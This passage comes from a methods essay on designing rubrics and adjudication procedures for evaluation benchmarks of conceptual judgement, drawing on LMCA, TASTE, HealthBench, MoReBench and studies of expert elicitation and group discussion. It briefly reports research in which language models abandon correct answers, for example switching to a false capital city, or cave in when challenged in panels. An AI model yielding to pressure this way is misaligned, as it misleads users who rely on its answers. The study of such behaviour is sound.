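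Scoring each dimension separately also shows where graders disagree. For example, the four graders agreed on the centrality of the critique of compulsory ethnic mixing, but their scores for its strength ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. A builder who sees this knows to examine the part of the codebook on strength.

### Anchoring the scale and ruling on borderline cases

A score of 0.3 can mean different things to different graders, so the codebook needs to define the points on the scale. LMCA defines a critique's strength by its effect on belief. A critique with a strength of 0.3 should lower someone's confidence in the claims it attacks from 100% to about 70%.

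Centrality is defined similarly. Suppose a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either of them is. Z then has a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If X is false, this drops to 0.50, a third lower, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. Few real positions have such clear probabilities, but the example gives graders a shared idea of what they are estimating.

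An overall score of 1 is for a high-quality critique that refutes the position, 0.5 is for a critique that poses a significant problem and has no extremely obvious answer, and 0 is for a critique that poses no real problem. Graders multiply centrality by strength, then adjust the result for other qualities. Insight and good writing might raise a score from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation buried in errors and waffle might get only 0.5.

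Next come rules for borderline cases. These are some of LMCA's:

- If a position is ambiguous, graders give extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.
- If a small and obvious change to the position would avoid the critique, the critique loses some strength. But if the position proposes a method, such as a technique for AI alignment, a critique that finds an easily patched loophole keeps full credit.
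- If a critique says only that a policy could have other downsides, without naming any, its strength is 0, because anyone who supports the policy already knows that policies can have downsides.

Rules like these reduce the need for judgement but don't remove it. The last rule applies a general principle that a critique gets little credit for saying what the position's author obviously knows. The published rubric explains this principle at some length, but graders disagreed about how it applied to the ethnic-mixing critique. Examples work best for items that closely resemble them.

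### Why only the product of centrality and strength is scored

Some critiques are easy to score on both dimensions. Suppose the position is that AI systems with perfect memory are potentially very dangerous, and a critic describes a harmless one to show that such systems aren't necessarily dangerous. The critique is strong because the example proves the critic's point, but its centrality is very low because the position is only that such systems are potentially dangerous.

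It is often less clear which claim a critique attacks. Suppose the position is a defense of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The critic argues that approval voting is bad because it fails a certain criterion and that criterion is extremely important. The critic is right that it fails the criterion, but the criterion isn't very important.

One grader may think the critique attacks the claim that approval voting is a good system. That claim is central, but the critique does little damage to it, so this grader gives a centrality of 1.0 and a strength of 0.3. Another may think it attacks only the claim that approval voting meets the criterion. The critique refutes that claim completely, but not much depends on it, so this grader gives a centrality of 0.3 and a strength of 1.0. The two graders are 0.7 apart on both dimensions, yet they agree about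 how much the critique damages the position:

$$1.0 \times 0.3 = 0.3 \times 1.0 = 0.3$$

Something similar happened with a real critique of approval voting in LMCA. The position is that voters can express their preferences honestly without having to vote strategically. The critique describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally and hates the third. If she is confident that the third can't win, she should vote only for her favourite, so she does have to think strategically.

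| Grader | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Fourth | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The first two graders are 0.27 apart on strength, but their products are almost identical and their overall scores are the same. The product doesn't remove every difference, as the fourth grader's scores show. Products of numbers below 1 also tend to be small, which makes the gaps between them look smaller.

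Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about centrality and strength separately. When they compare a model's detailed ratings with a person's, they use only the product of the two. They kept both dimensions in the rubric because separating them helps graders think and understand each other's scores. According to Epoch AI, the main LMCA score now uses only the overall ratings.

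Scoring only the product can hide which model misunderstood a critique. One model may rate the critique as missing the point, and another may rate it as addressing the point but arguing badly, yet both sets of ratings can give the same product.

### Piloting, measuring agreement and revising

Several graders should independently try the draft codebook on a small sample. The sample needs some difficult items, because agreement on easy ones is weak evidence that the codebook works.

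A pilot can also reveal problems with the grading procedure. Some of LMCA's early graders could see where each critique came from, so knowing that a language model wrote it could have affected their scores. The team soon hid the source. It later hid the tags on items as well, after it began using some that could influence scores.

A small pilot can't measure agreement precisely. If two graders agree on 40 of 50 yes-or-no items, their agreement rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A pilot this size can reveal a dimension that clearly isn't working, but not whether the second draft of a codebook is slightly better than the first.

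Builders should measure agreement on each dimension separately, before graders discuss their scores, and keep the original grades even if graders later revise them. They also need something to compare the result with. On 209 critiques that two LMCA researchers both graded, the second researcher's ratings differed from the first's by an average of 0.139, on a measure that gives half its weight to the overall score and most of the rest to the product, correctness and clarity. GPT-5, the best model the team tested at the time, differed from the first researcher's ratings by 0.208. If the second researcher had differed by that much, the ratings could not have shown that GPT-5 was a worse grader than a human expert.

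The builder should revise the codebook only where it caused the disagreement, not where a grader missed a sentence. Cooper and colleagues plan to consider clearer guidance on what background knowledge to assume, and a better way to record that a vague critique is clearly inadequate. But they also think part of the problem was the items themselves. Positions that include more background leave less doubt about what the author already knows. They also suggest choosing positions that need detailed critiques, because graders are less likely to read a sophisticated argument into a vague critique than to read in a simple one.

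It helps to record which version of the codebook each grade used, because a change in the rules can look like disagreement between graders. In one test of agreement, the main LMCA grader had scored many of the critiques under earlier versions of the rubric.

Finally, graders should apply the revised codebook to new items. Agreement on the pilot items will probably rise because the new rules were written to settle those disagreements, and graders may also remember the answers. If alpha rises from 0.45 to 0.75 on the pilot items but is only 0.50 on comparable new ones, most of the improvement doesn't carry over. Ideally, some of the graders should not have helped revise the codebook, because most people who use the published version will have only the text.

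### Merging categories

Another way to increase agreement is to give graders fewer categories. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what language models do when a user challenges their answer. The study collected 32,340 replies from 14 models and sorted them by whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. A model grader labelled all the replies, and a human expert labelled 320 of them.

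Kappa between the model grader and the expert was only 0.52. It rose to 0.67 when Alnasser and colleagues combined "maintained" with "modified" as "keep", and "abandoned" with "replaced" as "drop". Kappa between the expert and a second human grader, who labelled 100 of the replies, also rose, from 0.54 to 0.67. Most of the disagreement had been about how much a claim changed rather than whether the model gave it up.

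Merging categories can never lower raw agreement, because two graders who chose the same label before will still have the same label afterwards. A rise in raw agreement is therefore not evidence that merging was a good idea. Kappa can fall after a merge, so its rise from 0.52 to 0.67 is more informative. However, that rise was measured on the same replies that revealed the problem, and a fresh sample might show a smaller gain.

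| Original category | Share of replies | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained | 65.0% | Keep |
| Modified | 18.4% | Keep |
| Abandoned | 15.1% | Drop |
| Replaced | 1.5% | Drop |

Merging categories hides how much a model revised its answer. When a user challenged the claim that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, one model apologised and repeated the date. Another said that the Wall was opened that day and mostly demolished later, which softens the original claim. Both replies count as "keep". In the other group, a model that stops giving medical advice and tells the user to see a doctor counts the same as one that abandons a correct answer for a false one, such as Edinburgh as the capital of the UK. The second error is much worse for someone who believes the reply.

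Alnasser and colleagues criticise earlier studies for recording only whether a model changed its answer. They keep all four categories in their results but advise more caution about the finer distinctions. This seems like a good compromise. A builder measuring only how often models give in to pressure can use the merged labels, but one measuring whether models make sensible corrections needs the "modified" category and a better definition of it.

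### Checklists written by experts

A checklist goes further and replaces one broad judgement with many small ones. Experts write down what a good response should contain or avoid, and graders decide whether it meets each criterion. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, works this way. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether responses met 34 criteria shared across many conversations. Most responses had two graders for each criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

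Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all the judgements were "met". Two people who guessed at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so kappa is just under 0.4. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. Raw agreement was slightly lower than in the original, but kappa was higher, presumably because "met" and "not met" were more evenly balanced.

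Borgohain and Mariathas found that some criteria were much harder to meet than others, but that physicians disagreed about them at similar rates. The criterion being applied explained 15.8% of the variation in whether responses passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. They conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise agreement much. This may be too pessimistic, because the result shows that none of the 34 existing criteria is much clearer than the rest, and a different style of criterion could still work better.

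Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the conversation was clear but the medical question was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. This fits Cooper and colleagues' view that context makes grading easier. But the criteria may also have differed between conversations. Criteria about asking for more context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30.0%, and physicians probably applied them more often when context was missing.

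These figures cover only the shared criteria, while most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-generated answers to medical questions, and about 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were specific to one conversation. The large set of physician judgements doesn't measure how well physicians agree on these conversation-specific criteria.

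*MoReBench* (2025) uses checklists for moral dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion had to be objective, specific to the scenario and limited to one aspect of the response. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed every checklist.

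When two experts independently decided whether responses from three models met the criteria, their kappa was 0.75. This is much higher than for HealthBench, perhaps because a criterion written for one scenario can be exact about what to look for. The comparison is rough, though, since the 0.75 comes from two people and the HealthBench figure from 186.

The kappa of 0.75 shows that two experts can agree on whether a response makes a certain point, but not that they would have put the same points on the checklist or given them the same weights. Those are the value-laden decisions, and the people who wrote and reviewed the checklists made them before grading began.

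### Agreement on something narrower

The main objection to codebooks and checklists is that graders may agree more because the evaluation now measures something simpler than what its builder cares about. For example, a checklist for moral reasoning could measure how many considerations a response mentions but not whether it connects them sensibly.

A higher reliability figure can hide this loss. Let $r$ be the reliability of the grades, and let $c$ be how well the grades would correlate with the construct if we could average infinitely many graders. The correlation between the actual grades and the construct is then

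$$c \times \sqrt{r}$$

Suppose a narrow codebook has a reliability of 0.90 but only a moderate connection to the construct ($c$ = 0.60), while a broader question has a reliability of 0.50 and $c$ = 0.95. If graders' errors are independent, averaging four graders' scores raises the reliability to 0.97 for the narrow codebook and 0.80 for the broader question.

| | Reliability of one grader | Correlation with the construct, one grader | Correlation with the construct, four graders |
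|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow codebook | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Broad question | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

In this example, the less reliable grades are more valid even with one grader, and the gap grows with four because adding graders averages out noise but can't restore what the codebook leaves out. If the codebook kept $c$ at 0.90, a single grader's scores would have a correlation of 0.85 with the construct, and the codebook grades would be the more valid ones. A builder therefore needs evidence about $c$, which agreement figures can't provide.

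One way to test a checklist is to use it to grade responses of known quality. For MoReBench, experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning about 30 dilemmas, and the checklists gave these significantly different scores. Other experts wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The average scores were 0.53 for the original conclusions and 0.55 for the opposite ones, so the checklists showed no sign of favouring one side, although a sample of 30 dilemmas could easily miss a small bias. Both averages are far below the maximum of 1, which suggests that the checklists include many items that good reasoning of about 500 words doesn't cover.

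Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that models score low on MoReBench partly because of its criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include, without requiring one particular line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against this rule, with a second model reviewing its proposed changes. This process rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 language models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

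Many of the original criteria also combined several conditions, despite the instruction to test one thing at a time. For example, a criterion might require an action to be suitable and humane, or require a response to identify a consideration and explain how it affects the conclusion. Graders can all agree that a response fails such a criterion even when the response makes the important point.

The experts' checklists also left things out. Zhu and Lazar had 11 models write their own checklists for 100 dilemmas and compared them with the experts'. They found 5,748 points only in the models' checklists and 2,542 only in the experts'. Some of the models' extra points were about how to present a balanced analysis, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that one could question whether these are moral considerations. Still, a response could make many reasonable points that earn no credit under the experts'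 checklist.

The higher scores don't prove that the rewritten criteria are more valid. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 to 7.6 points, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but the new criteria could also be too easy to satisfy. Regrading the experts' low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning with the rewritten criteria would help decide between these explanations. If the three levels still got clearly different scores, the criteria would have become fairer without becoming too lenient.

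Builders can also test their codebook by trying to game it. For a checklist, they could write one response that mentions every consideration without connecting them, and a shorter one that reasons well about the few that matter most. If the first scores higher, the checklist rewards coverage more than reasoning. MoReBench raises a similar concern, that longer responses have more chances to meet criteria, and so reports a second score, which is the original score divided by the model's average response length in thousands of characters. A model that scores 60 with an average of 2,000 characters drops to 30, below one that scores 40 with an average of 1,000. This correction makes brevity part of the construct, which is reasonable only if the builder wants to measure brevity.

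The most direct test is to ask several experts who haven't seen the codebook to rank some of the responses by the original, broad question. Their average ranking will be imperfect, but it doesn't depend on the codebook's rules. If the codebook's scores match that average better than a single expert's ranking does, that is some evidence that the codebook removed noise and kept most of the construct. If they match it worse, the responses that the experts ranked high but that scored low under the codebook are the best place to look for what it leaves out.

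## Settling disagreements by discussion and adjudication

Even with a good codebook, graders will give some items different grades. A builder who wants one label per item then needs a way to choose it. The graders can vote, a more senior grader can decide, or the graders can discuss their reasons and grade again. The graders should first grade independently, because grades they gave together can't be used to measure how reliably they grade separately.

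### Votes and senior rulings

The simplest procedure is a majority vote. In one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, three people labelled each item and the majority label was used. All three chose different labels for 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), and a senior researcher chose the label for those.

A vote needs no meeting, but it doesn't take the graders' reasons into account, and it helps only if graders tend to be right. If three graders make mistakes independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time when each grader is right 70% of the time, but only 35% of the time when a critique is so misleading that each has a 40% chance of seeing through it. A grader who noticed that Aunt Dahlia's hidden "ought" was in the other premise could easily be outvoted two to one.

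A senior grader can instead rule on the disputed items. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two people independently answered questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. When their answers differed or only one of them had answered, a senior haematologist reviewed both responses, with the supporting evidence and comments, and gave a final answer. If the haematologist abstained too, the researchers excluded the question.

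This saves work because the senior grader looks only at disputed items. Seeing both answers also helps the senior grader spot evidence that one grader missed, but it means the ruling isn't an independent third opinion, so a builder shouldn't count it as extra agreement.

When a senior grader's interpretation prevails in discussion, it matters whether that grader's experience is the reason. In *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), two experts labelled the parts of an argument by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz and settled all their disagreements through discussion. On one part of the labelling scheme, they mostly chose the interpretation of the expert who had used the scheme longer. They concluded that the disagreements came mostly from unequal experience. That's plausible, but they would also have chosen that expert's interpretation if the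 newer expert had simply deferred.

Experience with a codebook is a good reason to trust someone about what it means, but status is a worse guide to questions of substance. *Expert Status and Performance* describes workshops in which experts made estimates that the researchers could check against the truth. The most highly regarded person in a group often did worse than the group's average after discussion.

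### Discussion and structured elicitation

Graders can also discuss their disagreements and then revise their own scores without having to agree. The TASTE researchers did this in pairs. Each researcher spent 90 minutes grading and 60 minutes in discussion for every five prompts (15 proposals). With 45 prompts and four researchers per prompt, that adds up to 54 hours of grading and 36 hours of discussion.

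Baig and colleagues compare this protocol to structured expert elicitation, a family of methods for getting estimates from experts when data are missing. The oldest well-known one is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers, usually over several rounds. The experts never meet, so they can't defer to whoever speaks most confidently, but they also can't easily question each other.

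The IDEA protocol, which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, explain for practitioners, does include a conversation. Its name stands for four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert looks into the question and privately gives a first estimate with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare evidence and check that they understood the question in the same way, but they don't try to reach a consensus.
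3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, usually by averaging them.

TASTE follows the first three steps with pairs, but in the fourth it uses one researcher's revised preference as each gold label instead of an average.

According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?*, people use this kind of expert judgement to estimate quantities and probabilities when they can't collect data. An expert who estimates how many birds live on an island is right or wrong even if nobody can count the birds. Facilitators can also test experts on similar questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Nobody can test experts this way on the strength of a critique of utilitarianism, so IDEA's good record in ecology doesn't show that it will improve conceptual grades.

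Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that most practitioners have to balance best practice against practical constraints, and that their choices affect the time required. To compare the procedures roughly, suppose 100 items take 10 minutes each to grade and graders disagree on 30 of them.

| Procedure | Who does what | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Senior ruling | Two people grade everything, and a senior grader spends 10 minutes on each disputed item | 38 |
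| Paired discussion | Two people grade everything, then spend 10 minutes together on each disputed item | 43 |
| Majority vote | Three people grade everything | 50 |
| Delphi, two rounds | Five people grade everything and spend 5 minutes reconsidering each disputed item, which takes a coordinator 10 minutes to summarise | 101 |
| IDEA | Five people grade everything, then spend 10 minutes on each disputed item with a facilitator | 113 |

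In this example, most of the cost of Delphi and IDEA comes from using five graders rather than from the discussion. The senior grader's time is also likely to be the most expensive and the hardest to get.

### What discussion did in TASTE

TASTE's design makes it possible to test discussion against people who weren't part of it. Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals and checked how often the two researchers in the prompt's other discussion pair agreed with it. They left out ties, so guessing would give 50% agreement. The next table shows the results for proposals written for the same prompt, with the number of preferences in brackets.

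| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for strong-confidence preferences after it. That comparison combines the effect of discussion with the effect of selecting for strong confidence. The figure was 59% for strong-confidence preferences before discussion and 49% for all preferences after it. The drop from 53% to 49% could be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points either way, but there is no sign that discussion brought a general improvement.

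Discussion may have produced the 68% by improving some judgements, or by helping researchers learn which of their judgements to be confident about. A researcher whose partner raised a good objection might keep the same scores but lower their confidence from strong to medium. The remaining strong-confidence preferences would then be more widely shared, even if nobody had changed their mind about a proposal. This would still be useful for building a benchmark, but discussion would have done more to separate the widely shared labels from the rest than to improve them.

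Baig and colleagues also tested averaging, which takes less effort than discussion. For the preferences that researchers were strongly confident about before discussion, they averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's earlier scores. On the 44 preferences that still had a gap of at least one point, agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than the 59% for individual scores. They take this as a sign that discussion adds information that the separate scores don't contain.

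That may be true, but the samples are too small to establish it. The margin of error is about 12 points for the 68%, 15 points for the 57%, and 19 points for the difference between them. These margins are probably too narrow, because they treat the preferences as independent when many come from the same researcher. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence preferences after discussion. For that researcher, agreement was 62%, compared with 59% for all their preferences before discussion. Nearly all the improvement came from the other 28 preferences, which belonged to six people.

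Agreement rose from 68% to 83% when only pairs of proposals whose overall scores differed by at least two points were counted, but only 18 preferences met this condition. Agreement on 15 of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to 96%. This is good evidence that agreement on such pairs is better than chance, but the sample is too small to tell whether the true rate is closer to 65% or 90%.

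A large gap was a sign of agreement only for strong-confidence preferences after discussion. Before discussion, strong-confidence preferences with a two-point gap had only 46% agreement (26 preferences). After discussion, medium-confidence preferences with the same gap had 45% agreement (47 preferences).

The same combination also did best for proposals written for different prompts, with 64% agreement for gaps of at least one point and 79% for gaps of at least two. The 79% comes from 135 comparisons, but many of them reuse the same scores, so they are less informative than 135 separate judgements. Different people may have graded the two proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each from the researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person whose preference they were checking. Using this method, they estimate 77% agreement on the finished benchmark. They also report 83% agreement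 for the 50 benchmark pairs on which another researcher had scored both proposals. This is separate from the 83% for 18 preferences.

They also collected grades from four of the ten researchers for another 24 prompts, using proposals generated in a slightly different way. Agreement was much lower, and they left these grades out of the main data because they considered them lower in quality. They may be right about the quality, but excluding a batch because its graders disagreed makes the remaining agreement look higher than a new team should expect.

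### LMCA's rating test

Cooper and colleagues tested discussion on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people graded all the critiques, a fifth graded the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. They first graded without seeing each other's scores, then discussed and revised them in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. The meetings took about eight or nine minutes per critique. If four people attended throughout, that is more than half an hour of combined time per critique, on top of the original grading.

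Cooper and colleagues measured how far each grader's scores were from the average of everyone's final scores, weighting the dimensions. The graders' average distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. The graders reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to a difference of 0.3 or less.

Three large disagreements remained. In one, the graders still found each other's interpretations implausible. The other two were about the lost legs and compulsory ethnic mixing.

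The fall in distance overstates how much the graders converged, partly because each grader's own final score is in the average. If $k$ people grade an item, $f_i$ is one grader's final score, $\bar f$ is the average of all the final scores and $\bar f_{-i}$ is the average of the other graders' final scores, then

$$f_i - \bar f = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\big(f_i - \bar f_{-i}\big)$$

A grader's distance from the full average is three quarters of their distance from the other graders' average when there are four graders, and five sixths when there are six. Correcting for this would put the final distances at roughly 0.07 to 0.09.

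The other problem is that the final average describes where the graders ended up. Suppose four graders all give a critique 0.50, and one then persuades the group to change to 0.80. Their distance from the final average falls from 0.30 to 0, which looks like a large gain in agreement even though they agreed perfectly before the discussion. If one grader refuses to move and the others give in, the stubborn grader will appear to have been right from the start. A better measure of convergence is the average difference between pairs of graders before and after discussion. To find out whether the scores improved, a builder needs to compare them with a standard that the discussion didn't produce.

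Much of the improvement may not have needed a discussion. Emery Cooper, the main grader, rechecked most of her scores before seeing other people's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Since all the final distances were between 0.058 and 0.069, rechecking accounts for about 70% to 85% of her total improvement. She could also see grades from the best language models, but felt that these helped little compared with rechecking. This is only one person's experience, measured against an average that includes her own scores. Still, rechecking takes one person a few minutes, so it makes sense to try that before organising a meeting.

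### Conformity and accuracy

People who discuss a disagreement often end up closer together. This is good if the person who was wrong changed their mind, but the less confident person may have just given in, and we can't tell which happened from the group's agreement alone.

Research on grant applications, which are similar to TASTE's proposals, suggests that this concern is justified. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, reviewers' scores generally move closer together after a panel discussion, but some studies estimate that discussion changes the funding outcome for only 10–13% of proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement between reviewers without making the final score more reliable, since two panels can each reach agreement on the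 same application but settle on different scores.

The best-known evidence in favour of discussion comes from a large experiment with factual questions. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then had one minute to agree on an answer in groups of five, then answered alone again. Averaging the answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the first answers of 1,400 people.

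A second chance to answer doesn't explain the result. Each group discussed only half of the eight questions, and on the questions that people reconsidered without discussing, averaging their second answers reduced the error by less than 3%. Cooper did benefit from rechecking, but a grader can reread the text and notice a missed sentence, whereas people guessing the height of a tower have nothing to reread.

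Navajas and colleagues also found that the groups' answers were better than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the members' first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. In a follow-up experiment with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their answers.

However, the benefit came from combining several groups. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent answers, and two groups' answers were no more accurate than the average of ten. Within each group, people's answers became more alike after discussion, but the groups' averages spread further apart. Combining the groups cancelled out some of their errors. If an evaluation has only one group discuss each item, the graders' answers become more alike, but there are no other groups' answers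 to offset their errors.

The same pattern could explain why overall agreement in TASTE didn't rise. If each pair of researchers moved towards its own shared view, partners would agree more with each other but no more with the other pair. Four percentage points are too few to show that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to compare agreement across pairs, as Baig and colleagues did.

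Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where people can easily judge whether the group's choice is correct. Later research has reproduced the benefit in several settings, but *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* says that researchers still have a poor understanding of when consensus helps and when it harms.

For discussion to settle a disagreement correctly, someone who is right probably has to be able to prove it. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes research on a "truth wins" effect, in which a single person corrects a mistaken majority. This happens when the group shares enough concepts for that person to demonstrate conclusively that an answer is right or wrong. The strength of the argument, not the person's confidence, predicts whether the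 majority will change its mind.

Some conceptual items meet this condition, such as the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia. But nobody can similarly demonstrate that a person born without legs is unfree to walk. If four graders came to agree about this after an hour of discussion, it would be hard to tell whether they had learned something or had just tired of arguing.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied this difference in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, where crowdworkers discussed how to classify texts in one objective and one subjective task. Whether the workers could resolve a case depended on the amount and cause of their initial disagreement, and on the amount and quality of their discussion. The study confirmed that discussion can make answers more accurate, but resolving a case doesn't show that the group found the right answer, which researchers can check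 only on questions with known answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false claim about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two AI systems about it, and chose again. In one condition, they then discussed the question in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Reading the debate raised these participants' accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, although the gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, which differs from the 63.0% before it by about one person.

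A majority vote on people's answers after the debate, without discussion, gave 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. These figures aren't clearly better than the 62.2% from discussion, but a vote doesn't require a meeting. The participants had already read the arguments on both sides, so discussion may have added little. Graders who have only read a critique and scored it alone could learn more from each other.

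Carro and colleagues also offer some support for TASTE's use of confidence. When they kept only judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. But discussion can also make people too confident. *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment* warns that group members may believe their estimates are better when their consensus is no more accurate. In TASTE, the number of strong-confidence preferences fell slightly after discussion, so the researchers don't seem to have made each other more certain.

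### Safeguards

The most basic safeguard is to keep the original grades. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) examined a biomedical dataset that included only labels on which at least two of three experts agreed. The experts' consistency varied much more before they resolved their conflicts, but users of a dataset usually don't see that stage. Cooper and colleagues instead add a revised rating as a new entry and keep the old one. The old ratings were needed to calculate how much the LMCA graders changed their ratings.

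Graders should also change a score only for a reason they can state. The LMCA graders had instructions to base changes on the arguments themselves, not just on others' disagreement. When a grader revises a rating because they overlooked something, the comments record the cause. "I had missed that the position covers only finite cases" is a good reason to revise. If three other graders think the score should be higher, that is a good reason to reread the critique, but not to change the score.

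This rule isn't enough, because someone who wants to end an argument can usually find a reason to agree. With three or more graders, a builder can also count how often graders in the minority move to the majority's side and how often the reverse happens. Carro and colleagues did this with panels of three copies of a language model, some of which were told to start from a false belief. Minority members changed their answers 25% of the time and majority members 8%. Members with the right answer gave it up at least as readily as those with the wrong one.

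When the panels had to reach a consensus, minority members changed their answers 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. People may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to make graders talk until they agree. Letting graders revise their scores privately removes some of the pressure to agree, because a grader can listen to the others and still keep their score.

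Private revision can also lose some of the benefit of discussion. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, 96 of 147 participants improved on their first estimate when they gave their group's consensus, but only 76 had improved when they later answered alone. Navajas and colleagues, however, found that the average of people's private second answers was more accurate overall than the average of the groups' answers. Since the evidence is mixed and a forced consensus hides any remaining disagreement, private revision seems the better default for conceptual items.

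Rank can create pressure too. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* summarises a trial of mixed grant panels in which agreement appeared to improve after discussion, but reviewers raised concerns about a perceived hierarchy. A builder can reduce this problem by having graders exchange anonymous written reasons before they meet, or by asking the most senior person to speak last.

Finally, the builder should test the revised grades against graders who weren't in the discussion. TASTE does this with two separate pairs of graders, so it needs four per item. To reduce the grading work, the builder can use four graders on a random sample of items and two on the rest. The outside graders should work from the same codebook without seeing the others' scores or notes.

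To find out whether the discussion itself helped, the builder can also randomly assign each item to be either rechecked by graders alone or discussed by them, and have outside graders score both sets. This would separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of a second look, which neither TASTE nor LMCA can do. However, the builder would need about 450 independent preferences in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in agreement from 59% to 68%. TASTE had 70 strong-confidence preferences before discussion and 58 after.

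### When to stop and record a split

A discussion can end when each grader can accurately explain the other's reason and neither has a new one to offer. The two TASTE researchers who disagreed about the proposal to look for traces of jailbreaks reached this point. The one who favoured it came to rate the two leading proposals equal, though she still put her favourite nominally first. The other still slightly preferred his. They agreed to disagree, and their reasons were clear enough for someone else to understand why they disagreed.

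Setting a time limit in advance helps. TASTE allowed an average of 12 minutes per prompt, which is enough to discover that someone misread a proposal but not to settle how much novelty matters in research. The builder should extend the discussion if graders are still finding misreadings when time runs out, but not if they are repeating themselves, because more time will then mostly favor whoever is more stubborn.

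The builder then has to decide what to do with the item. In SafeTutors, 57 of 1,500 items had inconsistent labels across two stages of grading. A senior researcher checked whether each item was faulty or just ambiguous between categories. The team removed the 21 faulty items and kept the other 36 but flagged them. This is better than excluding every unresolved item, which would leave only the cases that graders find easy.

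When graders remain split, the record should include each grader's first and final scores, the reason for any change, and a sentence on what they still disagree about. The average alone would be misleading. For example, the four overall scores for the critique about the lost legs average 0.63, which looks like a moderately favourable verdict that everyone could accept, but three graders found the comparison compelling and the fourth did not.

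## Keeping the disagreement in the labels

The builder can also plan from the start to keep disagreements like the one over the lost legs as data. Some ways of doing this require almost no extra resources, while others require many graders and information about each one.

### Publishing every label

The simplest method is to publish each grader's label for each item, identifying graders by anonymous codes. Users can then calculate a majority or an average themselves, and they also have the individual labels, which can't be recovered from a majority. The codes let users tell whether one grader dissents on every item or the group divides differently each time.

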